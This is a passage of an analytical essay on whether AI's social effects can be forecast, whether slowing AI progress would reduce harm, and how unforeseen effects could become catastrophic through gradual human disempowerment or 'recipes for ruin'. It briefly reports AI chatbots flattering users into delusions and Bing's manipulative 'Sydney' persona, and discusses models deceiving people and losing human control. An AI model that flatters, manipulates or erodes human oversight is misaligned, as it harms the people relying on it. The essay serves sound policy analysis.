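The institute has also asked for conditional forecasts, which employment forecasters have neglected. In a study published in 2025, it asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI systems could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but testing suggested that it had already done so by early 2025.

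So they were at least five years out on the capability, and nobody can yet score them on the consequence. If the risk really is 1.5 per cent a year, the chance of getting through *n* years without such an epidemic is:

0.985ⁿ

If the experts are right, the chance of having had no epidemic is still about one half after 46 years, so decades without one would be only weak evidence that they had exaggerated the risk. A single epidemic next year would not prove them right either.

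Even where social questions do have answers, comparing them with capability questions is difficult. Forecasters commonly measure error like this, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

error = (probability − outcome)²

A superforecaster who gave the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3 per cent chance has a squared error of about 0.95, close to the worst possible. Someone who said in 2024 that American unemployment had a 98 per cent chance of staying below 10 per cent throughout 2025 has a squared error of 0.0004. The second forecast required no insight, because unemployment rarely moves that far in a year, so the difference in scores doesn't show that AI's social effects are easier to predict than its abilities. Like the scoring in the Fragile Families Challenge, a fair comparison would measure how much better forecasters did on each kind of question than a simple rule,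 such as assuming that the latest trend will continue.

Nobody appears to have made that comparison for AI, so we don't know whether its social effects are forecast less accurately than its capabilities. In 2025 the institute began regularly asking a panel of several hundred experts to answer forecasting questions. Some are about social effects, such as how many adults will use AI for companionship every day. Many of the answers won't be known until 2030 or later.

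## Whether slower progress would help

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) called his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". His predictions about society were mostly wrong about the direction of change, as he conceded to one of the two on a podcast. Narayanan and Kapoor are his intellectual opponents, and this is a single essay, so it can't settle whether AI's social effects are harder to forecast than its abilities. But it is some evidence against the hope that slower progress would make those effects foreseeable, because slower progress would mainly give forecasters a better idea of what AI will soon be able to do, which Kokotajlo already had.

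Ball's third premise is that slower capability progress does not remove the obstacle to foresight. Even if he is right, people might use extra time to repair harms they did not foresee. Whether they would get that time depends on what slows down.

### Capability, diffusion and institutional response

People who argue about the pace of AI often mean different things by it. Some mean how quickly AI's capabilities improve, and others mean how quickly people adopt it. A third kind of pace is how quickly legislatures, courts, professions and schools change what they do once AI causes a problem.

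Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of law firms adopting a research tool built on a new language model. If the tool invents court cases and lawyers cite them, judges and bar associations will need new rules. The time they take to write and enforce those rules is part of the institutional response.

*AI as Normal Technology* relies on the gap between what AI can do and how widely it is used. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform economies over decades, because organisations must change their habits and procedures before a new model makes much difference to them, and better models do not speed up that change. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, quotes some of their evidence. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working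 hours. The critic objects that a survey of adults leaves out companies' automated use of models and probably misses the heaviest individual users.

Diffusion can also speed up when capability hardly changes. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found a disappointing advance in ability. But it chose automatically when to reason at length, and use of such models rose sharply.

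Some industries have changed much faster than the decades-long pace Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI had gone from barely being able to write a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. These companies are unusual because they build the tools and don't need a regulator's approval to change how they write software. By contrast, Ball told 80,000 Hours that it might take 15 to 20 years, or longer, to connect all the American military's equipment through a common software system.

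Institutions usually respond even more slowly. Amodei thinks AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to act. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They add that individuals tend to change their habits slowly but predictably, while it is much less certain whether or when an institution will reform.

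Diffusion would also continue if capability progress slowed or stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI's social effects over the next three to five years "anyone's guess", even if only the capabilities that existed in 2025 spread. This comes close to stating Ball's third premise, although both writers expect gradual change. They also mention chatbot companions and "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions during long conversations with a chatbot that flatters them. In their view, these took most observers by surprise. They and others had warned of mental health problems in general, but didn't know what form the harm would take or how to avoid it.

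### How much harm happens before a correction

Suppose that an AI product has a harmful effect nobody predicted. The response time is the period from the start of the effect to its effective correction, and during that period more people start using the product. If use doubles at regular intervals, then:

growth in exposure = 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

| Use doubles every | Response takes 2 years | Response takes 5 years |
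|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4-fold | 32-fold |
| 2 years | 2-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 4 years | 1.4-fold | 2.4-fold |

If the product harms 10,000 people at the start, use doubles every year, and the response takes five years, the product will be harming 320,000 people by the end. If use doubles every four years instead, it will be harming about 24,000. Nobody foresaw the effect in either case, but the faster spread harms about thirteen times as many people. Speed therefore affects the amount of damage even if it doesn't affect how predictable the damage is.

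A popular product can realistically double its users every year. Narayanan and Kapoor say that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months and apparently had only 200 million a year later. They cite this as evidence that growth had slowed, but doubling in a year is still very fast for an institution that needs five years to respond.

The formula depends only on the ratio of the response time to the doubling time. Cutting the response time from five years to 15 months would help as much as slowing the spread from doubling every year to doubling every four years. So a government that can't slow AI down might get the same protection by reacting faster.

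Capability progress does not appear in the formula, but it matters indirectly, because better models attract more users and a new ability can bring a new kind of problem. Suppose each generation of models causes one serious problem and institutions take five years to deal with each. If a new generation arrives every year, institutions will be dealing with five problems at any one time. If one arrives every four years, they will usually be dealing with one, and sometimes two. In this example, slower capability progress would help a great deal even if nobody foresaw any of the problems.

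Narayanan and Kapoor instead conclude from slow diffusion that people needn't worry as much about how fast capabilities improve. They argue that AI does its good and harm when people use it, so there are many chances to intervene between the laboratory and society. That is reasonable where a hospital or a bank has to approve a system before using it. But they also point out that a company can now give a new ability to hundreds of millions of people at once. In the 1990s, people often used the internet at work or at a friend's house for several years before they could afford it at home, and they learned its risks as they went. With AI, people have to decide whether to use each new ability as soon as it appears. Slower releases would give them more time to learn the risks.

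### What to do with the extra time

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, has asked what the extra time from slower progress would be for. Herbie Bradley, an AI policy researcher, replied that ten years is enough for society to adapt.

Ten years was enough time to adapt to ride-hailing, since California had a legal category for it within three years of ordering Uber to stop. Social media has taken longer. Australia's ban on accounts for children under 16 took effect in December 2025, more than 18 years after the iPhone went on sale, and researchers still disagree about whether the harm the ban addresses is widespread. Adaptation may take longest where people can't agree on what the effect is. Taxi owners could see at once who was taking their customers, while parents and legislators had to argue for years about whether phones were making teenagers unhappy. Bradley could therefore be right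 about AI's more obvious effects but wrong about the less obvious ones.

Achiam's question is a stronger objection to a pause than to slower diffusion. A one-year pause delays the start of an unforeseen harm by a year, but the harm then spreads as fast as it would have without the pause. If institutions still need five years to respond, exposure still grows 32-fold. The pause helps only if people already know what to work on, or use the year to get better at dealing with surprises in general. Slower diffusion helps even without that knowledge, because it limits how far a harm can spread while people are still working out what it is.

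In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the same question as Achiam and explained why his answer had changed. He thought the slowdown proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn how to control later models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By September 2026 he thought that researchers could learn plenty from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on preventing misaligned behaviour could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure. He also wanted the public to have more time to decide how society should use AI, though he said much less about what that time would achieve.

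Amodei's earlier essay suggests why it is hard to prepare for social effects in advance. He recalled that in 2023 and 2024 his company, Anthropic, expected serious risks from AI but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. Laws written then might have imposed pointless duties on companies and missed the worst dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The company had used the time to collect information, which was probably sensible, but had no remedy ready.

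In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause in November and argued for slowing down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He and his colleagues think making the risks very small will take many years of slower progress, because nobody is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. They want to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to gain time to negotiate a slowdown with China.

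Lifland also estimated how much delay the proposals would produce. One of Amodei's ideas is to forbid companies from using a much more capable new model to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. If this rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, Lifland estimates that AI research would be fully automated about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. He estimates that Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next large model by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the real delay would be slightly longer. These are medians from a forecasting model of events that have not happened, so the exact figures mean little. But the delays are short compared with the years a legislature can take to respond to an unexpected social problem.

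Both sides in this dispute want time mainly to work on a problem they have already identified, which engineers can study in a laboratory. They disagree about how long that work will take. Neither expects a pause to show how offices, families or political parties will use AI.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the most detailed argument of this kind. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) writes that developing advanced AI safely depends on three things. *Safety progress* is the ability to build more capable systems safely, *risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast the danger, and *capability restraint* is the ability to hold back development when safety requires it. He argues that safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. If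 developers build each generation of AI before they know how to make it safe, they may eventually build one that kills or disempowers everyone. He writes that people are accepting that "our plan is to die" if they accept that this could happen and still rule out restraint.

A company can restrain itself by "burning a lead", which means using its advantage over competitors to spend more time on safety, but only for as long as the lead lasts. Longer delays require other companies and countries to slow down too, and many people assume that no country would do so while its rivals could race ahead.

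Carlsmith uses invented numbers to show that this does not follow. Suppose a country puts the chance of human extinction at 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the country has a reason to race too. But if the rival is going slowly, racing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, so the country may well prefer to go slowly too. Each country's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument fails if either government thinks the danger is imaginary.

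He also describes ways restraint could fail or do harm. Governments can count and inspect large stocks of computer chips much more easily than they can stop researchers from finding better algorithms. As algorithms improve, building a dangerous system takes fewer hidden chips. For example, if a secret project has a hundredth of the computing power that a treaty forbids, and better algorithms every year double what each chip can do, the project will reach the forbidden level of capability in less than seven years. An international system of control might also concentrate power in a few hands, or help authoritarian countries catch up.

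One of the dangers Carlsmith worries about is an "overhang", in which advances accumulate during a period of restraint and then reach a society that has not adapted to them. If ten years of restraint ended with ten years' advances being released in a single month, people would have no practice with the intermediate stages. Employers and schools would find restraint far more useful if it spaced out the advances instead of storing them up.

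Carlsmith is most confident about "building the brakes", by which he means acquiring the ability to slow development if stronger evidence of danger appears. This also suits unforeseen harms better than a pause agreed in advance, because people could slow development after noticing a problem. But brakes on research would do little about harm caused by models already in use. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes that governments control research and use separately, by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research and taxing the deployment of systems above a certain level of capability. Amodei suggests milder ways of slowing AI's effects on jobs, such as tax incentives for firms that keep their staff and insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work. These measures would give workers more time to adjust without requiring anyone to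 predict which jobs will disappear.

### Slow change that still surprises people

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that institutions may adopt AI slowly but denies that this makes AI similar to electricity or the internet. It argues that the speed of adoption is a fact about the institutions rather than about AI. Earlier technologies helped people think and act, whereas AI may come to do the thinking itself, which would be a new kind of change even if it took fifty years. If this argument is right, slower progress would not make past technologies a better guide to AI's effects, though it would give people more time to discover how AI differs from them.

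The essay's best example of slow change is computer chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996, after programs had been improving for nearly three decades, he predicted that the world champion Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to nil. Kasparov won by four points to two, but lost the rematch in 1997. For years afterwards Kasparov argued that a person and a computer playing together would beat the strongest computer, but by the essay's account the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Two chess players are not a fair sample of forecasters, and they were predicting what machines could do rather than how society would respond. Still, they had far more time to watch the trend than anyone has had with language models.

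The election forecaster Nate Silver argues that AI would have profound and unpredictable effects on politics even if it had only a fraction of the impact that people in Silicon Valley expect. The spread of 3G supports him. It moved European votes by only a few points, but that is enough to decide many elections. A slower or weaker AI boom could also change who governs a country, and the new government's decisions might be the boom's largest effect. Silver's claim is mainly about the size of AI's impact, but slower progress would also mean a smaller impact at any given date, and he gives no reason to expect politics to be predictable if the impact is below some threshold.

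Slow harms are also easier to overlook. The first farmers could not have noticed a loss of height spread over centuries. A sudden event gets attention, as the break-in at Hugging Face did in July 2026. By September, Amodei was citing it as one of two reasons for slowing the whole industry, and he had promised outside evaluators ongoing access to his company, similar to what its employees have. If the agents had done the same damage gradually over ten years, people probably would not have responded so quickly.

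This complicates the doubling example, which assumed that the response took five years whether use spread quickly or slowly. Response time includes the time people take to notice a problem. Suppose instead that a product harms 10,000 people at first, nobody notices until it harms a million, and correction takes a fixed time after that. The table counts harm in person-years, so one person harmed for two years counts as two.

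| | Harm doubles every year | Harm doubles every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Time until anyone notices | 6.6 years | 27 years |
| Harm before anyone notices | 1.4 million | 5.7 million |
| Total if correction then takes 1 year | 2.9 million | 6.8 million |
| Total if correction then takes 5 years | 46 million | 14 million |

If institutions act within a year of noticing, the slow harm does more than twice as much total damage, because it went unnoticed for so long. If they need five years, the fast harm does over three times as much. The two do equal damage if institutions take a little under three years. Real harms don't become visible at a fixed number of victims, so the table is only a guide to which factors matter. Slower progress helps most when institutions can already see a problem but are slow to act on it. When the main difficulty is noticing the problem, better statistics might help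 more.

### The version of the premise that survives

Slower diffusion usually gives people more time to correct a harm before it becomes large, and slower capability progress leaves institutions with fewer new problems at once. Ball hasn't claimed that speed makes no difference to what happens. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also say that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time to shape AI's effects. They object when protecting existing arrangements becomes an end in itself, as they think it has in the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

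The premise is much stronger if it concerns only foresight. Slower capability progress does not reveal what uses people will invent, how competitors and governments will react, or which early accident will matter. At most, it gives forecasters a chance to watch one stage before the next begins. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial society might look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect to be better able to anticipate the stage after advanced AI once they can see advanced AI.

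Longer stages would give people more years of warning, as they would in a chaotic system. They would help less if the early stage were misleading, as the first decades of printing were for the Church.

So the third premise holds in a limited form: slowing capability progress will not, by itself, make people's responses to AI foreseeable. Ball's conclusion that people should expect large surprises even if progress is slow requires no stronger premise. But a surprise can be large because it changes many lives or because it does a great deal of harm before anyone can stop it, and the pace of diffusion affects the amount of harm much more than the number of lives changed.

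## Whether unforeseen consequences could be catastrophic

Most surprises from technology fall far short of catastrophe. Ride-hailing caught taxi owners unprepared and ruined some of them, but it did not endanger whole societies. Ball concludes that AI will bring large surprises even if progress is slow. To conclude that one of these surprises could be a catastrophe for humanity, we would have to add that it could do enormous harm that people couldn't undo.

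Human extinction would meet both conditions. It is harder to say when a loss of power is irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. People who overthrow a dictator after forty years would not meet this definition, however much they had suffered. Depending on AI would not be enough either, because people can depend on a technology and still decide what to use it for, as they do with electricity.

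Researchers often divide the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone intends harm, and accidents, where a system does something its developers did not want. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that this division leaves out *structural risk*, the danger that a technology will change people's circumstances and incentives so that they do harm without meaning to. For instance, if one army lets AI pick targets in seconds, its rival may feel obliged to do the same, and then neither has time to call off a war that began with a false alarm. A catastrophic emergent consequence would usually be structural, since nobody designs emergent consequences.

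*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the gradual loss of human control as an unintended result of many agents' actions, with no single defining event. Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed a version in which moderate harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

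### Losing influence gradually

The fullest argument of this kind comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and boycott. The less visible but more important reason, in their view, is that none of these systems has ever been able to run without people. They fear that AI will remove this need, even if it never turns on anyone and its abilities never jump suddenly.

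People have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. Pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, wages disappear, and firms have less reason to make what people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks, but AI may be able to do those as well.

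This outcome could happen even if no firm wants it. A company that has a person check every decision will be slower than a competitor that doesn't, and may go out of business. People might also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which would make it harder for them to compete even before AI was ready. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of a person and an AI assistant. If such teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, the drift could start long before AI can do any job alone.

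Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. If the economy grew tenfold while the share people control fell from 100% to 20%, they would have twice as much as before but no say over the other 80%. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs. If their incomes doubled but AI companies bid up the price of land, energy and food fourfold, they could buy only half as much of these as before.

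The argument about culture is more speculative. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on. This limits how harmful they can be, because a belief that destroyed everyone who held it would disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and read cultural material, so a harmful idea might one day spread mostly among machines. As an early example, Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney also spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture can spread without people.

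Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In what political scientists call *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, governments tend to answer less to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also answer less to its citizens, and it might have less need for human police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. It might also predict and prevent protests.

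Governments could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the government for their living just when the government had stopped depending on them for revenue. Companies that profit from AI would also spend some of their money on changing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the economy, the state and culture could all stop serving human interests together, perhaps permanently, and that people might eventually be unable to keep themselves alive. They add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

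### Whether people would let it happen

Technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is because economies and states still needed people, so AI might not have the same effect if it removes that need. Their explanation is hard to test because every society so far has needed its people.

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that a model processes), says that most citizens of rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend a lot of oil money on their citizens. Their situation looks more like relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little political say. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in the late 1960s and remains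 one, so a country's institutions before the oil money arrives seem to make a large difference. But every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, so a state run by AI would be a harder test.

The most thorough criticism comes from Jedlička (2026). In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe societies sliding towards disaster, with each change strengthening the next, without meaningful opposition. He thinks real societies would argue, organise and fight. People act on what they believe a technology will do, so a movement against AI could form well before AI had displaced many workers.

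Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and resist, and argue that resistance would face pressure from several directions, since companies, governments and individuals would all gain something in the short run from using more AI. That would make resistance hard, but people have won hard political fights against rich industries before, including tobacco, which Kulveit and colleagues themselves give as an example of corporate influence. Jedlička instead thinks that the mere expectation of superhuman AI might cause a sudden break in society, and that conflict over it might do more damage than the technology. If he is right, gradual disempowerment becomes less likely, but that may not lower the chance of some other catastrophe.

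In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If governments will always need human officials, they will keep one of the ties to their citizens that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

Machines own nothing under present law, so the profits of an automated economy would go to shareholders, and a few people could gain too much power over the rest. Kulveit and colleagues accept that danger but think the owners might lose control too, because AI would do too much work, too quickly, for anyone to oversee. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses their argument alongside three kinds of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes. AI systems might exercise power over people (domination), take away their ability to get what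 they need (incapacitation), or become the ones whose decisions shape the future (disenfranchisement). A shareholder who receives dividends every year from a company she can't understand would have suffered only disenfranchisement.

### Ball's worries and *The Silent Consensus*

Ball is sceptical of rogue AI but shares some of these fears. When he compared AI to the market, he called it a new "meta character" in world history and said that people would write only part of its profile. He also told 80,000 Hours that it would be hard to tell whether researchers had learned to make AI do as it is told, because AI would be creating a great deal of economic value either way. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a thriving economy could hide relative disempowerment.

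Ball thinks economic output will be much higher in 2040 than today, but he doubts that this guarantees well-being. In his view, growth under capitalism has mostly been good for people because capital and labour needed each other. That balance, like the nation-state, depended on the technology of the time. If AI upsets it, the result could be the society of rent collectors that he compared with early farming. Some of the rents might come from legally protected positions, such as the right to appear in court as a lawyer. Most other people would be left with work they do for each other, such as home care, religious practice or sex work.

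These fears are hard to reconcile with Ball's hope that AI will take over most of the technical work of the American government, leaving a small number of people to make the political decisions. He pointed out that the early federal government had about 1,000 employees. But Kulveit and colleagues count officials who can question or refuse orders among the protections they most want to keep. A government of 1,000 people and a million obedient machines could do far more than George Washington's, and fewer people would be able to stop it. Ball seems aware of the general problem. He began his August 2026 post introducing his team at OpenAI with James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers" are enough protection against power. He wrote that the team would ask how a free society can preserve individual rights and agency.

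In October he spoke on the subject at Harvard, in the lecture that became *The Silent Consensus*. He said that the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which machines replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson, he thinks people in the industry accept this future because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", whether or not they think it is good.

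Part of his case against inevitability is that today's AI has caused less unemployment than believers in displacement would have predicted. This is weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues, who include a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do all of them. The usual reasoning behind such models is that while some tasks still need a person, each improvement in the other tasks makes that person's time more valuable. One would therefore expect the labour market to hold up in the early years, whether or not people later lose their place in it.

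Ball also rejects the idea on moral grounds, saying that he detests the "sense of inevitability" and refuses to accept "the forfeiture of human primacy". His objection gives people a reason to resist but does not show that they will succeed. Believing that they can succeed may still matter, because if everyone who could build or defend human institutions thought the effort pointless, their inaction would help make the prediction true. Ball complains that the industry has no "positive vision for our institutional future", and he wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities.

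If companies run by AI start to beat companies run by people, Ball said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have to go. *Gradual Disempowerment* bases its argument on the same competitive pressure. So Ball and Kulveit disagree more about whether machines will win this competition than about what would follow from it.

The essay also suggests why people might fail to deal with a slow danger they had heard about. Ball opens with the serious flaws that AI systems had just found in some of the internet's core infrastructure, an episode some people were calling "Black October". He expects a series of such emergencies to leave governments making much of their AI policy in a hurry, with little time for longer-term questions.

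### Castle Bravo and undiscovered dangers

A technology can also hold a danger that its inventors have missed. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million. The additional 9 million tons were about 600 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

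The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would turn into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that releases a great deal of energy when it fuses. They thought lithium-7 would do nothing, but fast neutrons broke it up as well, producing much more tritium than planned. More than a thousand people were seriously exposed to radioactive fallout, and Nielsen writes that many died, though the number is disputed.

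Unlike Uber, this surprise came from the physics of the bomb. It would have been the same in any society, and more experiments on lithium-7 could have revealed it beforehand. The designers also knew what kind of event to expect and when, and misjudged only its size. The amount of fuel in the bomb limited the damage. A surprise of this sort could become a global catastrophe only if the harm spread by itself, as a virus does, or if many people could easily cause it.

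Physicists had already considered a case with no such limit in 1946, when they investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and kill almost everything on Earth. They correctly calculated that it could not. Nielsen is glad that the error was about lithium rather than about igniting the atmosphere.

Nielsen worries that nature contains "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap, easy to make and able to end humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea that such technologies exist the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. Nielsen thinks superintelligent AI would very likely discover some, because anyone who understands part of nature well enough to do good with it can usually do harm with it too. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern biology, but also to nuclear weapons. In 1960 only great powers could threaten humanity's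 existence, and maintaining that threat took a sizeable part of the world's resources. Nielsen argues that by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly made much smaller groups capable of world-changing destruction.

That trend is worrying, but it does not show that a recipe for ruin exists. Some candidates have looked less dangerous on closer inspection. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a small number of hydrogen bombs containing cobalt could make the world uninhabitable, but Nielsen doubts they would be as destructive as Szilard expected. Nobody can use the number of discoveries people have survived to estimate how many such recipes remain undiscovered.

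Nielsen's argument depends partly on speed. AI might find new dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people have, while defences often need the cooperation of a whole society and therefore improve at the pace of its institutions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one major discovery in 10,000 is a recipe for ruin, that people make ten major discoveries a year, and that their defences never improve. Their chance of surviving a century is:

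0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

If AI made discoveries ten times faster, there would be 10,000 in the century, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall to about 37 per cent. But the risk from the first thousand discoveries is the same 10 per cent whether they take a century or a decade. In this example, slower progress postpones the danger, and it reduces the total risk only if people use the time to improve their defences. Nielsen has considerable faith in people's ability to respond to problems as they arise, as long as superintelligence does not speed everything up.

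AI had begun to produce surprises of this general kind by December 2026, when new findings about weaknesses in encryption led American agencies and eight large technology companies to urge a rapid move to newer methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warned that AI will gain abilities that people were "not considering in advance", some with terrifying consequences. Yet in this case the newer methods were already available. Cryptographers had developed them to protect against a quantum computer that nobody had yet built, and they turned out to help with a threat that few people had expected.

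### Change that outruns correction

A more general argument does not depend on jobs or weapons. It says that AI will change society so much, or so fast, that people won't be able to steer. Put in steps, it goes something like this:

1. AI will change many parts of society at once.
2. People keep society close to what they want largely by noticing problems and correcting them.
3. AI will cause problems faster than people can correct them.
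4. Most of the ways in which a society could be arranged would be much worse for people than the ones they would choose.
5. Therefore, society could end up far from what people want.

The third step is where the argument assumes speed. A simple formula shows how much work this assumption does. Suppose that each year society drifts some distance from what people want, and that people correct a fixed share of whatever gap has built up:

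next year's gap = this year's gap + drift − (share corrected × this year's gap)

The gap stops growing when people correct as much each year as drift adds. Its size is then the yearly drift divided by the share of the gap that people correct each year. If drift adds 1 unit a year and people correct a quarter of the gap, the gap settles at 4 units. If AI makes the drift ten times faster and people still correct a quarter of the gap each year, it settles at 40. Nobody can measure such a gap, and people disagree about what they want, so the formula only helps to separate the two causes of a large gap, fast drift and slow correction.

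Now suppose the drift is only a tenth of a unit a year, but people can no longer correct it. The gap passes 4 after 40 years and keeps growing. Fast progress would make the outcome worse, but the argument doesn't require it if AI weakens people's ability to respond, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. They also think AI could speed up cultural change, leaving people less time to develop what they call "antibodies" to new kinds of manipulation.

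The fourth step can be disputed even if progress is very fast. Most imaginable societies may be terrible, but people don't choose among them at random. As long as people still have money and votes, companies and politicians have reasons to offer them things they want, and even an unplanned change can happen only if many individuals make choices that allow it.

### Whether unforeseen effects might be good

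The strongest objection to all of these arguments is that unforeseen effects include good ones. If nobody can predict AI's effects, then nobody can predict that they will be bad, and pointing out how little people know gives no more reason to expect harm than benefit.

History gives the objection some support. Ball thinks it shows that most unforeseen effects will be good, and even Nielsen writes that the benefits of technology have so far mostly been worth the harm, though he also lists the harms of asbestos, leaded petrol, DDT and CFCs, whose inventors all meant to help. But the record can't include a discovery that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it, and no amount of research can remove that bias.

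One reply is that some losses are permanent. Imagine that each surprise moves humanity one step up or one step down, and that it can never recover if it reaches the bottom. If good surprises are more common than bad ones, the chance that it eventually hits the bottom is:

chance of ruin = (chance of a bad surprise ÷ chance of a good one)^(steps above the bottom at the start)

| Share of surprises that are good | Chance of ruin, starting 10 steps up | Chance of ruin, starting 20 steps up |
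|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 52% | 45% | 20% |
| 55% | 13% | 1.8% |

When good and bad surprises are equally common, ruin is eventually certain. Having no idea which kind to expect is therefore much less comforting than it sounds if one of the possible losses is final. But the table is also some support for optimism, because it makes a large difference if good surprises are slightly more common than bad ones, or if humanity starts further from the bottom. The example leaves out surprises big enough to take humanity to the bottom in one step, which are the ones Nielsen fears most.

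The reply also works only for permanent losses, and people have recovered from many that looked hopeless at the time. Kulveit and colleagues point out that oppressive systems in the past still relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. They think AI could remove that limit. So the claim that gradual disempowerment would be irreversible depends on AI being able to replace people almost everywhere, and is no more certain than that. Extinction would be permanent either way. Good changes can last, too. Smallpox has been gone since the 1970s, and doctors won't forget how to make vaccines.

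Another reply is that competition makes harmful surprises more likely. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that fires at once. But competition also gave people cheap food and better phones, because firms were competing for customers with money to spend. Whether it helps or harms people depends on what competitors must do to win. Competition will often keep working in people's favour if they keep their incomes and votes, but if they lose them, firms may compete mainly to serve machines or the few people who own them.

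This reply predicts which way things will go and why, so it no longer rests on ignorance. Anyone who accepts it must reject the strong form of Ball's second premise, that nobody can usefully forecast how people and institutions will respond to AI. They would have foreseen the kind of harm, though they could still be surprised by which firms hand over control first or which government stops listening to its voters.

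## How to make policy when consequences cannot be foreseen

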